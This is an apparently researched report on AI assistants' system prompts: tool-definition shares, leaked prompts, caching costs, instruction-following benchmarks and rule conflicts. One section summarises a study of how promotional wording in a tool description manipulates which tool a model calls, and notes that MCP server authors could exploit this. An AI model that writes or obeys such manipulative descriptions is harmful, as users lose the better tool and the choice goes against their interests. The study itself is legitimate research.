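### Comparing companies

AI World's *System prompts and what they tell us about the chat*, published on 10 July 2026, compares several companies' prompts using another method. AI World took leaked prompts from a GitHub collection and had a language model sort their paragraphs by topic. Prompts had grown at most companies, though OpenAI's had become slightly shorter with GPT-5.6. Text about memory and personalisation had grown especially fast. The prompts for Grok and Alibaba's Qwen Plus were very short, perhaps to save time or money.

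Claude's prompts had the largest share of guidance on behaviour. AI World found about 2,500 words on safety and wellbeing in the Fable 5 prompt. It found about 300 words of safety text in the GPT-5.6 prompt, which cover what the shopping feature may sell.

Counts by Patsakis and colleagues suggest that prompt length explains much of Anthropic's lead. Their program found 6,192 mentions of harmful subjects in 97 Anthropic files and 1,042 in 113 OpenAI files, but the rate per 10,000 words is 69 for Anthropic, 66 for xAI and 37 for OpenAI. A company with a short prompt may also rely more on training or on separate safety filters, like those that redirect some Fable queries to another model.

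### How long the Fable 5 prompt is

AI World puts the Fable 5 prompt at about 25,000 words, 43% more than the 17,501 that Patsakis and colleagues counted. They probably counted different copies. AlphaSignal's *Claude Fable 5 Prompt Leak Is a User Manual for Long-Running Agents* describes a copy with 1,585 lines, while Sankrityayan's copy has 3,826 lines and a full memory section. File size is a better guide to length than line count, which depends on formatting. If the 120-kilobyte copy had 17,501 words, it would average about 6.9 characters per word, including spaces, which is plausible for English mixed with some code. The researchers may therefore have used a copy of that size and AI World a longer one, although no source confirms this. The choice of copy makes little difference to the safety share. AI World's 2,500 words on safety are 10% of its total, close to the researchers' average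 of 8.9% across the five leaks.

These lengths are close to the 16,739 words that Breunig counted for Claude in May 2025, and the leaked Opus 4.6 prompt is shorter. The chat prompts in the collection average 5,630 words, but some are far longer.

A later leak may be longer. Penligent's *Claude Fable 5.1 System Prompt Leak* describes a 269-kilobyte, 2,195-line file from September 2026. At 6.9 characters per word, that would be about 39,000 words. Anthropic may have added text for the new model, or the person who captured the prompt may have had more features switched on.

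## February 2025 to August 2026: how much of a coding assistant's prompt is tool definitions

Recorded requests from coding assistants allow far more accurate counts than leaked chatbot prompts do. In the August 2026 releases, the latest that Paixão and colleagues recorded, tool definitions made up 77% of Claude Code's first request, 72% of Qwen Code's, 63% of OpenCode's, about 40% of Codex's and 19% of Gemini CLI's. The figure for Claude Code is probably too high for many users, because the recording method seems to have switched off a feature that withholds some definitions.

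### Shares in five assistants

The researchers chose widely used assistants whose old versions anyone can still download. They counted the characters in the first request that each release sent to its main model. They didn't use later requests because those also contain the model's replies and the results of its tool calls, which vary from run to run and would make it harder to tell whether a difference between two releases came from the developers.

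Some assistants send the user's text to a smaller helper model before calling the main one, for instance to get a title for the session. The researchers' server answered these requests with a made-up title and waited for the request to the main model.

| Assistant | Developer | First release in the study | Requests recorded | Tool share, latest release | Tool share, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
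| Claude Code | Anthropic | February 2025 | 493 | 77.4% | 79.6% |
| Qwen Code | Alibaba | July 2025 | 120 | 72.3% | 52.5% |
| OpenCode | Anomaly | June 2025 | 907 | 63.2% | 60.9% |
| Codex | OpenAI | April 2025 | 174 | 40.5% | 12.1% |
| Gemini CLI | Google | June 2025 | 192 | 18.9% | 35.0% |

The tool shares of Claude Code and OpenCode are now close to their medians. Codex's share has changed the most, from 12% in the median release to over 40% in the latest, while Gemini CLI's has fallen. The medians weight every release equally, so months with many releases count for more.

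Tool definitions can make up most of a request whether it is short or long. OpenCode's latest request is the shortest of the five at 29,387 characters, about 18,600 of them in tool definitions. Qwen Code's is the longest at 124,873 characters, 90,317 of them in tool definitions.

The assistants also ran with different models. Claude Code and Gemini CLI used their default models, OpenCode used OpenAI's GPT-5, and Qwen Code used an Alibaba model. Codex used OpenAI's o4-mini in its early releases and then GPT-5. The shares might differ with other models.

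### Twenty tools in Claude Code

The latest Claude Code release in the study, version 2.1.243, sent 74,078 characters and defined 20 tools:

| Part of the request | Characters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the Workflow tool | 19,290 | 26% |
| Rest of the tool definitions | 38,056 | 51% |
| System prompt | 9,517 | 13% |
| Messages, settings and formatting | 7,215 | 10% |

The tool definitions total 57,346 characters, six times as many as the system prompt. A third of that text describes one tool, Workflow, which coordinates several model sessions on one job. Claude Code sent the full description even though the test message didn't require that kind of coordination.

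To see how much this tool affects the result, subtract its description from both the tool definitions and the whole request:

(57,346 − 19,290) / (74,078 − 19,290) = 38,056 / 54,788 ≈ 69%

Tool definitions would still be by far the largest part.

### Whether the recording changed the result

By default, Claude Code withholds the full definitions of tools from MCP servers and some built-in tools until the model searches for them, according to Anthropic's developer documentation, *tool search*. Core tools such as Bash, Read and Edit always load at the start. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, from July 2026, also states that Claude Code defers loading some of its own tools.

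But before version 2.1.304, tool search was off for users who had replaced the address of Anthropic's servers, unless they explicitly turned it on. People change the address to send requests through a company gateway or, as Paixão and colleagues did, to record them. The latest release they recorded was 2.1.243, so tool search was probably off in their recording.

An oddity in the study's data supports this. Claude Code's full definitions disappeared from the recordings with version 2.1.69 on 5 March 2026 and returned a day later with version 2.1.70. Anthropic's list of changes for version 2.1.70 includes a fix for users with third-party gateways, after which tool search detects a redirected connection. The definitions may therefore have come back only for people whose requests did not go straight to Anthropic.

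If so, 77% is accurate for someone behind a gateway that Claude Code treated this way, but too high for someone with a direct connection. The size of the overestimate depends on which of the 20 tools Claude Code withholds. If Workflow's description were the only text missing, the share would be the 69% calculated above.

### Rules inside tool descriptions

In Claude Code, Qwen Code and OpenCode, most of the text in the tool definitions is prose, including rules of behaviour. In the description of the Workflow tool, for example, Anthropic restricts its use to cases where the user has explicitly asked for several sessions to work together.

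The description of Bash, the tool that runs terminal commands, includes instructions for making commits, which are saved sets of code changes with a short message. In 492 of the 493 recorded releases of Claude Code, these instructions tell Claude to add a line naming itself as co-author. Researchers use the line to find code that Claude wrote, so if Anthropic deleted the instruction, Claude would seem to contribute less to public software, even if it wrote just as much. OpenCode had a similar instruction until August 2025.

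Zechner (2025), in *cchistory*, compared Claude Code's requests from version 1.0.0 to version 1.0.67 and found several more rules of this kind. Anthropic had added a ban on unrequested emojis to the system prompt and repeated it in the descriptions of the file-editing and file-writing tools. In the search tool's description, it told the model to always use that tool for searches and never run the equivalent terminal command.

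A rule can also move between the system prompt and the tool text. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes*, a comparison from September 2025, records that Anthropic deleted the system prompt's instruction never to commit changes unless asked, and added a "Git Safety Protocol" that contains the same rule and others against destructive commands. The protocol is about ten lines long, but the system prompt gained only seven lines in total, so the protocol must be in the tool text. Someone who compared only the two system prompts would have concluded that Anthropic now allowed Claude to commit changes without asking.

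An advantage of putting such a rule in a tool's description is that the harness sends the rule whenever it offers the tool, even in a second session with a different system prompt, and omits it when the tool isn't available. Changing a tool's description can also change how often models call the tool, according to an earlier study cited by Paixão and colleagues.

The system prompt does contain some coding rules, including one on comments, the notes that programmers leave in code for human readers. In 186 recorded releases, up to version 1.0.128, Anthropic told Claude in capital letters not to add any comments unless asked. Anthropic removed this rule in version 2.0, and from version 2.1.154 it told Claude to match the amount of commenting in the existing code. The policy changed five times in 18 months, so two people who gave Claude Code the same task could get differently commented code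 if they had different versions.

### What fills the instruction text

Paixão and colleagues also sorted the instruction text by purpose. They split it into 349,404 pieces of about a sentence each and defined twelve categories. Two researchers independently labelled 12,862 pieces from 66 requests. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A third researcher settled the disagreements.

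A language model, GLM 5.3 Flash, labelled the full set, and its labels matched the researchers' for 93.4% of the sample. The keyword program that Patsakis and colleagues used on chatbot prompts labelled 73% of its sample correctly, so this breakdown is probably much more accurate, although the categories differ.

The table gives the result for the latest releases, in rounded shares of the instruction text. A dash means that the category is absent.

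| Subject | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI | OpenCode | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating with the user | 14% | 39% | 7% | 38% | 23% |
| Analysing, changing and checking code | 1% | 13% | 20% | 22% | 9% |
| Using tools | 4% | 20% | 28% | 8% | 20% |
| Which tasks to do, and how independently | 17% | 9% | 10% | 12% | 5% |
| Memory between sessions | 11% | – | 11% | – | 13% |
| Permissions and operations that are hard to reverse | 2% | 2% | 3% | 7% | 12% |
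| How to weigh content in the conversation | 5% | 2% | 9% | – | 2% |
| Lists of skills, subagents and tools | 37% | 10% | 10% | 5% | 12% |
| Identity and facts about the session | 8% | 6% | 4% | 7% | 3% |

In every assistant except Gemini CLI, more of this text covers how the model should talk to the user than how it should work on code. This may be partly because users have to follow what the model is doing across many steps. The models have also had extensive training in programming, so they may need less instruction in it.

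Text about permissions and risky operations takes up little of the main request in most of the assistants, but a count of the main request misses safety instructions sent in other requests. In August 2025 Zechner found that Claude Code sent terminal commands to a smaller model with a separate prompt that asked it to look for signs of hidden commands. If the model found any, Claude Code asked the user for permission.

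Claude Code is unusual in that over a third of its instruction text consists of lists of skills and subagents. Skills are packaged instructions that the model can load for a task, and subagents are separate sessions to which it can hand work. Instructions on what to do made up 85% of this text in April 2026, but fell to 54% after version 2.1.154.

Advice about tools makes up 3.5% of Claude Code's current instruction text, compared with 27% in the median release. Anthropic still explains the tools to Claude in the tool definitions, which take up 57,346 characters of the same request.

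Some coding assistants put instructions outside the system prompt, so even a complete copy of it would not include all the instruction text. Claude Code places its list of skills in a message after the user's text. In Qwen Code, 14% of the instruction text is in messages labelled as the user's.

### Growth in bursts

From the first recorded release to the latest, Codex's request became 7.8 times as long, Qwen Code's 4.5 times, Claude Code's 2.3 times and Gemini CLI's 1.4 times. OpenCode's shrank by almost a quarter.

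Most of the growth in Claude Code and Qwen Code came from tools:

| | Claude Code | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|
| Tool definitions, first release | 21,005 characters | 9,317 characters |
| Tool definitions, latest release | 57,346 characters | 90,317 characters |
| Approximate tool share, first release | 65% | 34% |
| Tool share, latest release | 77% | 72% |
| Approximate part of the growth due to tools | 87% | 83% |

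The approximate figures come from the growth factors. Claude Code's latest request has 74,078 characters, 2.3 times as many as its first, so the first had about 32,000. Tool definitions therefore already made up about two thirds of Claude Code's request in February 2025, while Qwen Code's first request was mostly instruction text.

New features explain part of the increase. Claude Code could hand work to subagents from its first recorded release, and the other four assistants gained this ability between June 2025 and March 2026. Developers of the four open-source assistants gave a reason for 444 of the groups of changes the study traced, and 127 of these groups involved a new or extended capability.

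The growth was very uneven. The median update that changed the instructions or tools altered between 0.6% and 2% of the request, depending on the assistant. For each assistant, five to ten large updates account for half of all the characters its developers edited.

Version 0.21.2 of Qwen Code added 65,282 characters of tool definitions, about four fifths of the total increase. Without that text, tool definitions would make up about 42% of the latest request instead of 72%. Qwen Code's position in the ranking therefore depends heavily on that release, and the next large update to any of the five assistants could change the order again.

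Developers also rewrote more of the instructions than the change in length suggests. Across the five assistants, they added 306,176 characters of instruction text in new passages and removed 263,685, for a net gain of 42,491.

Some of the replaced text came from competitors. In June 2025, 87% of the pieces of OpenCode's instruction text appeared word for word in Claude Code's. Between September and December, up to 90% matched Codex's. Qwen Code began as an adaptation of Gemini CLI and later adopted Claude Code's guidance on memory and to-do lists. By August 2026, at least 95% of each assistant's pieces appeared in none of the other four, so the similar tool shares of Claude Code and Qwen Code can't be the result of shared instruction text.

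### How Claude Code assembles its prompt

Zechner had to run each version of Claude Code to see its full prompt, because the program fills gaps in the text when it starts. Old versions would not run once a newer one was available, so Zechner wrote a script to remove the version check. The script sent each version the message "hello" and saved the resulting request.

The recordings show finished prompts but not the rules that produce them. Those rules became visible in spring 2026, when Anthropic accidentally leaked Claude Code's source code. At that time, the program could build a system prompt from 29 parts. Only eight were always included, and the wording of several of those varied.

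| Part | When Claude Code included it |
|---|---|
| Ground rules, tone, care with risky actions, facts about the computer | Always |
| Advice on coding | Unless the user had chosen a style that replaced it |
| How to ask the user a question | If the question tool was available |
| How to keep notes between sessions | If memory was set up |
| Which language to use | If the user had set one |
| Instructions from MCP servers | If a connected server supplied any |
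| Limits of 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final answers | Only for Anthropic's employees |
| Branch, recent commits and unsaved changes | If the folder was under version control and the user had not switched this part off |

Claude Code also gave the model different writing instructions when the user was an Anthropic employee. It told the model to write for a reader who could not see most of its work, while for outside users it asked for extreme brevity. Outsiders who record their own traffic can't see the employee version.

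The order of the parts helps with prompt caching. A marker, which the model never saw, separated text that many users could share from text specific to one session. Frequently changing information comes late, as the date does in Claude's chat prompts. According to Anthropic's documentation, the branch, status and recent commits come at the very end of the system prompt.

Claude Code applied similar conditions to its tools. The leaked code contained about 50 tools, not counting those from MCP servers, and many had their own rules for when to include them and what text to put in their definitions. The request that Paixão and colleagues recorded in August contained 20 definitions. It came from a bare installation, and a programmer with a large project and several add-ons would send a different prompt.

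### First requests and whole sessions

The largest disagreements between published figures arise because people count different things. In *Five CLIs Walk Into a Context Window*, de Ridder ran five coding assistants on the same model, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, and had each try three times to fix the same bug planted in Express.js, a widely used web framework.

The table compares the lengths of the tool definitions and the system prompt in characters. It also shows the tools' share of everything in the model's context during the task.

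| Assistant | Tools | Tool definitions | System prompt | Tool share of the two | Tool share during the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 0 | 0 | 1,300 | 0% | 0% |
| pi | 4 | 2,200 | 4,200 | 34% | at most 9% |
| Cline | 11 | 13,500 | 11,100 | 55% | 12% |
| OpenCode | 10 | 22,100 | 1,600 | 93% | 24% |
| Claude Code | 18 | 62,600 | 15,600 | 80% | 55% |

For Claude Code, the 80% is close to the 79.6% median in the larger study. OpenCode's 93% is doubtful because de Ridder also describes several paragraphs of examples in its system prompt, which would hardly fit into 1,600 characters. A comparison from May 2026, *Claude Code, OpenCode, and π (pi)* (2026), gives the length of that prompt as about 9,500 characters. At that length, the share would be 70%, much closer to the 61% to 63% that Paixão and colleagues found.

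During the task, the assistants read files and ran commands, and the results accumulated in the context. The tool definitions stayed the same length, so their share fell. In one run with pi, a request for the project's full history returned 52,662 characters, about 24 times the length of pi's tool definitions. "Over three quarters" and "about half" can therefore both be correct for Claude Code at different points in a session.

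How far the tools' share falls depends on the task as well as the assistant. This task was a small bug, and a longer job would usually lower the share further. Averages over all requests can also mislead, because about nine of the 21 requests Claude Code made per task, on average, were short calls to a smaller model.

Aider is an extreme case because it has no tools. It sends the model summaries of the project's files, and the model replies with the complete text of each file it changes. Aider saves space on definitions but can't run tests. It was the only assistant that failed one of its three attempts.

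### Units, add-ons and models

The comparison of Claude Code 1.x and 2.0 is in lines. The system prompt shrank from 188 to 169 lines and the tool text from 869 to 851, so the tool text's share of the total rose from 82% to 83%. These percentages are close to those measured in characters, but lines vary in length, and adding line breaks would change the count.

Tokens are the most useful unit for cost, but some published token counts are estimates. AI Hero describes a small program that records Claude Code's requests and lists the largest tools. It lists the Workflow tool at 21,229 bytes and about 5,307 tokens, which is the number of bytes divided by four. *Claude Code, OpenCode, and π (pi)* seems to estimate tokens for the parts of a request the same way. A share based on such estimates is really a share of characters. Structured text, with its brackets and quotation marks, often needs more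 tokens per character than prose, so tool definitions may make up a somewhat larger share of the tokens.

The number of tools matters more than the unit of measurement. AI Hero's recording lists 69 tools with 154,946 bytes of definitions, about 2.7 times the size of the definitions for the study's 20 tools. Some of the additional tools probably come from MCP servers. AI Hero also records requests by changing the address of Anthropic's servers, which could switch off tool search in versions before 2.1.304.

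Users may not notice the extra tools. In de Ridder's first measurements, Claude Code had 22 tools instead of 18 because of a forgotten MCP server for a chat program. The server's four tools added only about 2,000 characters, but Claude Code sent them with every request.

The choice of model can change the result even when the version of the assistant stays the same. Systima's *Claude Code Sends 4.7x More Tokens Than OpenCode Before Reading Your Prompt* (2026) reports about 33,000 starting tokens for Claude Code and 7,000 for OpenCode with Sonnet 4.5. It reports a smaller gap with Fable 5, because Claude Code sends newer models a much shorter system prompt. If the tools stay the same, a shorter system prompt raises their share. A figure for tool definitions is therefore useful only if it comes with the assistant's version, the model, the add-ons and the point in the session.

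### A counting error that tripled one add-on

Claude Code's `/context` command lists how many tokens each part of the context uses. For a time, it overstated the size of MCP tools. It reported 45,018 tokens for XcodeBuildMCP, an add-on with about 60 tools for building Apple software. A single call to Anthropic's token counter with all those tools gave 15,282.

The counter includes some wording that Anthropic adds to any request with tools. A real request contains that wording once, but `/context` sent each tool to the counter separately and added up the results, so it counted the wording once per tool. If there are n tools and the added wording has h tokens, the total is too high by:

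(n − 1) × h

A test with a tiny tool gives the size of h, the shared wording. One copy of the tool came to 587 tokens, and two copies in the same request came to 672. The second copy added 85 tokens, so the shared wording takes up about 502. For 60 tools, the formula predicts an excess of 59 × 502, or about 29,600 tokens. The actual excess was 29,736.

The error made the add-on seem to fill 22.5% of a 200,000-token context window, when it really took up less than 8%. Anthropic apparently fixed the command in January 2026, and `/context` then showed 12,600 tokens for XcodeBuildMCP with all its tools switched on.

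## What a long prompt costs and how well models follow it

Prompt caching makes it cheap for a coding assistant to resend its system prompt and tool definitions with every request. It doesn't make the instructions easier to follow, because the model still has to take all the text into account in each reply.

### How prompt caching works

A model first reads the input and computes intermediate results for every token (prefill), then writes the reply one token at a time (decoding). Output tokens cost about five times as much as input tokens, according to Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions*, but a typical Claude Code request has tens of thousands of input tokens and only a few hundred output tokens.

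The intermediate results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the provider can store the results for the start of one request and reuse them for the next, up to the first token that differs.

Anthropic charges up to twice the normal input price to store tokens and a tenth of it to load them. If an assistant sends the same N tokens at the start of k requests, they cost as much as this number of ordinary input tokens:

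N × (w + r × (k − 1))

Here w is the price of storing a token in the cache and r is the price of loading one, both as multiples of the normal price. Without caching, a customer who sends 33,000 tokens, about what Systima measured for Claude Code, in each of 40 requests pays for 1.32 million tokens. With w = 2 and r = 0.1, the customer pays the equivalent of 33,000 × (2 + 39 × 0.1), or about 195,000 tokens, which is 15% of the uncached cost. At these prices, caching saves money from the third request onward.

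The saving from caching depends on the text staying the same. A single change near the start of the text, made partway through the session, adds about 63,000 tokens to the cost. Making such a change before every request would raise the total to 2.64 million tokens, twice the cost without caching.

Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* (2026) mentions such mistakes by the company's own developers: a detailed timestamp in the system prompt, tool definitions that changed order at random, and updates to a tool's arguments. Claude Code's requests begin with the tool definitions, followed by the system prompt and the conversation, so a change to one tool can invalidate nearly the whole cache. Users cause the same expense if they switch models mid-session, because each model has its own cache. The cache also expires after an hour for subscribers and, by default, after five minutes for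 customers who pay by the token.

Caching therefore gives developers a reason to keep tools in the request even when the model shouldn't use them. Claude Code, for example, has a plan mode in which the model may explore a project but not edit files. Removing the editing tools would invalidate the cache, so Anthropic leaves them in place and sends a message telling the model not to edit. Because the model can still call those tools, this design needs either a model that follows the instruction or a harness that blocks the call.

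### Two measurements that seem to disagree

In July 2026, Systima recorded the requests of Claude Code 2.1.207 and OpenCode 1.17.18, both running Sonnet 4.5 in an empty folder with no add-ons. Claude Code started with 33,000 tokens and OpenCode with 7,000. The start of OpenCode's requests was identical in every run, so the provider stored it once per session. The start of Claude Code's requests changed during sessions, so the provider had to store tens of thousands of tokens again. On the same task, Claude Code wrote up to 54 times as many tokens to the cache as OpenCode.

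On the forum Hacker News, the company's account, systima (2026), explained that it had chosen an older model for the test mainly to save money and expected the starting figures to "barely move" on a newer one. But when the company repeated the test with Fable 5, the ratio fell from 4.7 to 3.3.

The requests also passed through a gateway, a program that let OpenCode use a Claude subscription. A critic in the same discussion quoted Systima's statement that the gateway added about 6,200 tokens. OpenCode's figure of 7,000 tokens probably excludes them, because it roughly matches the 29,387 characters that Paixão and colleagues recorded. But the redirected connection probably switched off tool search in this version of Claude Code, so a user with a direct connection might start with fewer than 33,000 tokens.

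The May 2026 comparison *Claude Code, OpenCode, and π (pi)* was more favourable to Claude Code. Its author gave three assistants a small invented project and a single instruction to say "hello". All three used Claude Haiku 4.5 through Amazon's cloud service, where storing a token costs 1.25 times the normal price. The last row of the table extends the author's figures to 40 requests.

| | Claude Code | OpenCode | pi |
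|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens, first request | 28,407 | 12,374 | 2,768 |
| Cost of first request | 3.91 cents | 1.70 cents | 0.31 cents |
| Cost of each later request | 0.31 cents | 0.14 cents | 0.31 cents |
| Cost of the same text over 40 requests | 16.1 cents | 7.0 cents | 12.4 cents |

On the first request, Claude Code cost more than twelve times as much as pi, a deliberately minimal assistant. On later requests they cost the same, because pi's request was below Haiku 4.5's 4,096-token minimum for caching and so every pi request cost the full price.

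Claude Code would lose that advantage in real work, because after pi had read a file or two, its requests would pass the minimum and the provider could cache them too. Pi's 2,768 starting tokens would then cost about 0.03 cents per request, a tenth of the cost of Claude Code's. *Claude Code, OpenCode, and π (pi)* acknowledges that pi would probably remain cheaper overall. Caching shrinks the cost difference from 3.6 cents on the first request to less than 0.3 cents on each later one, but the ratio stays at about ten to one.

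The author sent only one request from each assistant, so the costs of later requests are also calculated. For these, the author assumed that the start of Claude Code's requests never changes, but Systima observed that it did. The two measurements are therefore compatible, and Claude Code's real cost depends on how well caching works in a particular version.

The share of input that a server can reuse can vary a great deal. For *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, the Belgian research institute imec ran Claude Code with a model on its own hardware. Because of a bug in version 2.1.233, the server could reuse only 30% of the input on average, compared with 97% with a corrected version. At Anthropic's prices, and ignoring the surcharge for storing tokens, the bug would make the average input token almost six times as expensive.

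Users also add to the prompt. Systima found that a 72-kilobyte file of project instructions from a real codebase added about 20,000 tokens to every request, and five modest MCP servers added another 5,000 to 7,000. It estimates that a working setup starts at 75,000 to 85,000 tokens. Subagents increase the total further because each one begins with its own prompt and tools. A small task that took 121,000 tokens in one session took 513,000 when Claude Code divided it between two subagents.

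Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* puts the average cost of Claude Code at large companies at about $13 per developer per working day, with 90% of users below $30. These figures cover all use of the program, and Anthropic does not say how much goes to system prompts and tool definitions.

### How accuracy falls as instructions multiply

In 2025 Jaroslawicz and colleagues gave 20 models between 10 and 500 instructions at once. Every instruction was of the same kind, to include a certain word in a business report, so a program could check the results. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, summarises what they found. With 500 instructions, even the best models followed only 68%. Accuracy declined in three patterns:

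- The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to a certain number of instructions, then became much worse and less consistent.
- GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined at a steady rate.
- GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout declined exponentially, with the steepest losses at the start.

With many instructions, most mistakes were omissions. With 150 to 200 instructions, the models missed those in the last third of the list noticeably more often than those in the first third. With far more instructions, the mistakes were spread evenly across the list.

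Newer models have the same weakness. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two Qwen models, but not the largest models of that summer, such as Fable 5. Each model received 960 requests, each with 10 to 160 rules on matters such as length, required and forbidden words, and the exact opening of the text. Eliav wrote the rules in four formats and put them in either the system prompt or the user's message. With 80 rules, no model produced a response that followed them all.

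This is a strict standard. If a model follows each rule independently with probability p, it follows all n rules with probability pⁿ. For 80 rules, that is 20% if p = 0.98 and under 2% if p = 0.95. Each model gave 160 responses at this level, so a model could follow about 95% of its rules and still give no perfect responses.

Formatting made little difference, and no model reliably did better with Markdown, the headings and bullet points common in system prompts. Where the rules were placed mattered at least as much for four of the five models at 160 rules. Putting them in the system prompt helped some models and hurt others, so it doesn't by itself make a model more likely to follow a rule. Developers train models to favour the system prompt when a user asks for something it forbids, but Eliav's test doesn't cover that situation.

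Other tests are closer to real products, but most of the available results are for older models. AdvancedIF, a 2025 benchmark that Kutomanov describes, has 1,645 expert-written conversations, some with requirements in a system prompt. A response passes only if it meets all of its criteria, which can number 20. GPT-5 passed 77.9% on average. SEQUOR, from 2026, tests whether models still follow constraints after 50 turns of conversation. Accuracy fell by more than 11% with one constraint and by more than 38% with several.

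Both benchmarks use another model to judge the responses, which can inflate the scores. In one 2025 test with ten instructions, a judge model passed 66% of the responses, while a program that checked the same requirements passed 21%.

*AGENTIF* (2025) tests models on instructions from real applications, including their system prompts. The best model followed every constraint in fewer than 30% of cases, and tool descriptions were among the hardest parts. All models scored close to zero on instructions longer than 6,000 words. The leaked Fable 5 prompt is about three times that long, yet the product works.

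The explanation is partly that models have improved since early 2025 and partly that most rules in a chatbot's prompt apply only occasionally. The procedure for children's medicine in the Opus 5 prompt doesn't apply to a question about Bergen's weather, while all of Eliav's rules applied to every response. The number of rules that apply at once is therefore a better guide to difficulty than the length of the prompt. No test described here measures how much the inactive rules distract a model.

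Kutomanov has proposed a unit for such measurements. In the test, a model replaces words in a meaningless text according to a list, and each replacement counts as one rule. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could handle 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, it could handle only about half as many. Nobody has measured a current model this way, and replacing words is much simpler than following a rule such as "be brief".

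### Instructions that conflict

The number of instructions doesn't explain every failure. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro obeyed a limit on characters per line 99% of the time when that was its only instruction, and Claude 3.5 did so 97% of the time. With five other instructions, the figures fell to 20% and 2%. Average accuracy on individual instructions fell much less, so something about this combination must have made the limit especially hard to keep.

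Models probably do worse as developers add more instructions partly because the instructions get in each other's way. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) found in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* that this tension is an important reason for the decline. Their method of correcting the model's response after it was written raised the share of instructions followed by up to 7 percentage points with two instructions, but only up to 4 with ten.

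Real prompts contain such conflicts. Mason (2026), in *Arbiter*, divided the text of Claude Code 2.1.50 into 56 blocks and labelled each one by subject and by type, for example as a requirement or a prohibition. Comparing blocks on the same subject revealed 21 problems:

| Problem | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 4 | "ALWAYS use" the to-do list tool, but never use it when making a commit |
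| Same rule in several places, with small differences | 13 | Read a file before editing it |
| Unclear priority | 2 | Work in parallel, but make commits in a fixed order |
| Unstated dependency | 2 | Plan mode restricts the editing tools, and another rule forbids using the terminal instead |

Mason calls the four contradictions critical, but a model could read the ban on the to-do list as an exception to the general rule, which is probably what Anthropic intended. Gemini CLI's prompt has a clearer conflict. Google told the model to explain each tool call in a sentence before making it, but also to write fewer than three lines and not narrate its tool use. The model can't follow all of these instructions in a task with several tool calls.

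Mason studied only the text of the prompts, so it is unclear how often these conflicts cause mistakes. Mason also had language models read the prompts and note anything interesting, which produced 152 findings for the three assistants. In a correction from October 2026, Mason acknowledged that nobody had recorded whether each finding was right. The 21 problems in the table don't depend on those findings, but only one person labelled them.

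Mason gives the length of Claude Code's "system prompt" as 78,000 characters, about eight times the 9,517 that Paixão and colleagues counted for version 2.1.243. The counts differ mostly because Mason includes more than 15 tool definitions and the instructions for commits. Mason's figure is comparable with the whole request in Paixão and colleagues' study, which had 74,078 characters. Mason's figures for Codex (22,000) and Gemini CLI (27,000) come from the code for their system prompts and probably leave out most tool definitions, so the three figures aren't comparable with each other.

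Mason also reports that Anthropic moved tool definitions out of the prompt between versions 2.1.50 and 2.1.71. But Claude Code's requests already had a separate list of tools. The apparent move may come from a change of source, because Mason took the earlier text from the program's installation package and the later text from live sessions recorded in March 2026.

The definition of "system prompt" also matters for finding conflicts. The instructions for commits are in the Bash tool's description, so the ban on using the to-do list was probably there too, while the rule to always use the list was elsewhere. A developer who checked only the system prompt, without the tool descriptions, would have missed the contradiction.

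### How the wording of a tool description changes its use

Even without a conflict, small changes to a tool's description can have large effects. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, tested this with questions that need exactly one tool:

1. They gave the model two copies of the tool, identical except for the end of the name.
2. They edited the description of one copy.
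3. They ran each question twice, with the copies in opposite orders, because models tend to pick the first tool. With identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 used the first copy correctly in 80% of cases and the second in 14%.
4. They compared how often the model used each copy correctly.

The single edit with the largest effect added a sentence with praise for the tool ("the most effective function for this purpose") and an instruction to call it at every opportunity. GPT-4.1 then used the edited copy correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%, a ratio of more than seven to one. Results were similar for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Combining several edits raised the ratio above eleven to one for both models.

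Some edits to a tool's description increased its use without adding information about what the tool does. GPT-4.1 used a tool over four times as often as an otherwise identical tool when the description included "actively maintained", and 43% more often when it named Google as the developer. Naming Google had no effect on Qwen2.5-7B. Longer descriptions also had a modest advantage across ten models, with 48% correct use compared with 39% for the originals.

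A choice between two identical tools is artificial, because the model can go only by their wording and order. The ferry company's chatbot has only one forecast tool, so an added boast would hardly matter there. But coding assistants have overlapping tools. A model can read a file with a dedicated tool or with a terminal command, and Anthropic uses emphatic wording to make it choose the dedicated tool. The results support this approach, although the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. They also suggest a risk for users of MCP servers, because the servers' developers write their own tool descriptions and could use the same wording to draw calls away from better tools.

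### Whether larger harnesses solve more tasks

In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether extra instructions and tools make an assistant better at programming. They ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with the same model, giving each release 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. Later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls but did not solve significantly more tasks, and some early releases did better than their successors.

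Longer prompts can't be the whole reason for the higher token use. Each round of tool calls resends the whole conversation, so an assistant that makes twice as many calls would use far more tokens even if its prompt stayed the same. The researchers also found that releases with many new features tended to solve more tasks (a correlation of 0.44, where 1 is a perfect match) but also used more tokens. Releases with many bug fixes used more tokens without solving more tasks. With only 50 tasks, the test could have missed a small overall improvement.

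imec compared different assistants instead of successive releases. It ran three of them on 64 tasks from another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, with two models whose weights anyone can download:

| Assistant | Solved, Qwen3.8-27B | Input tokens | Solved, GLM-5.3-Flash | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 33 | 446 million | 32 | 480 million |
| Codex | 31 | 331 million | 33 | 192 million |
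| pi | 28 | 349 million | 32 | 366 million |

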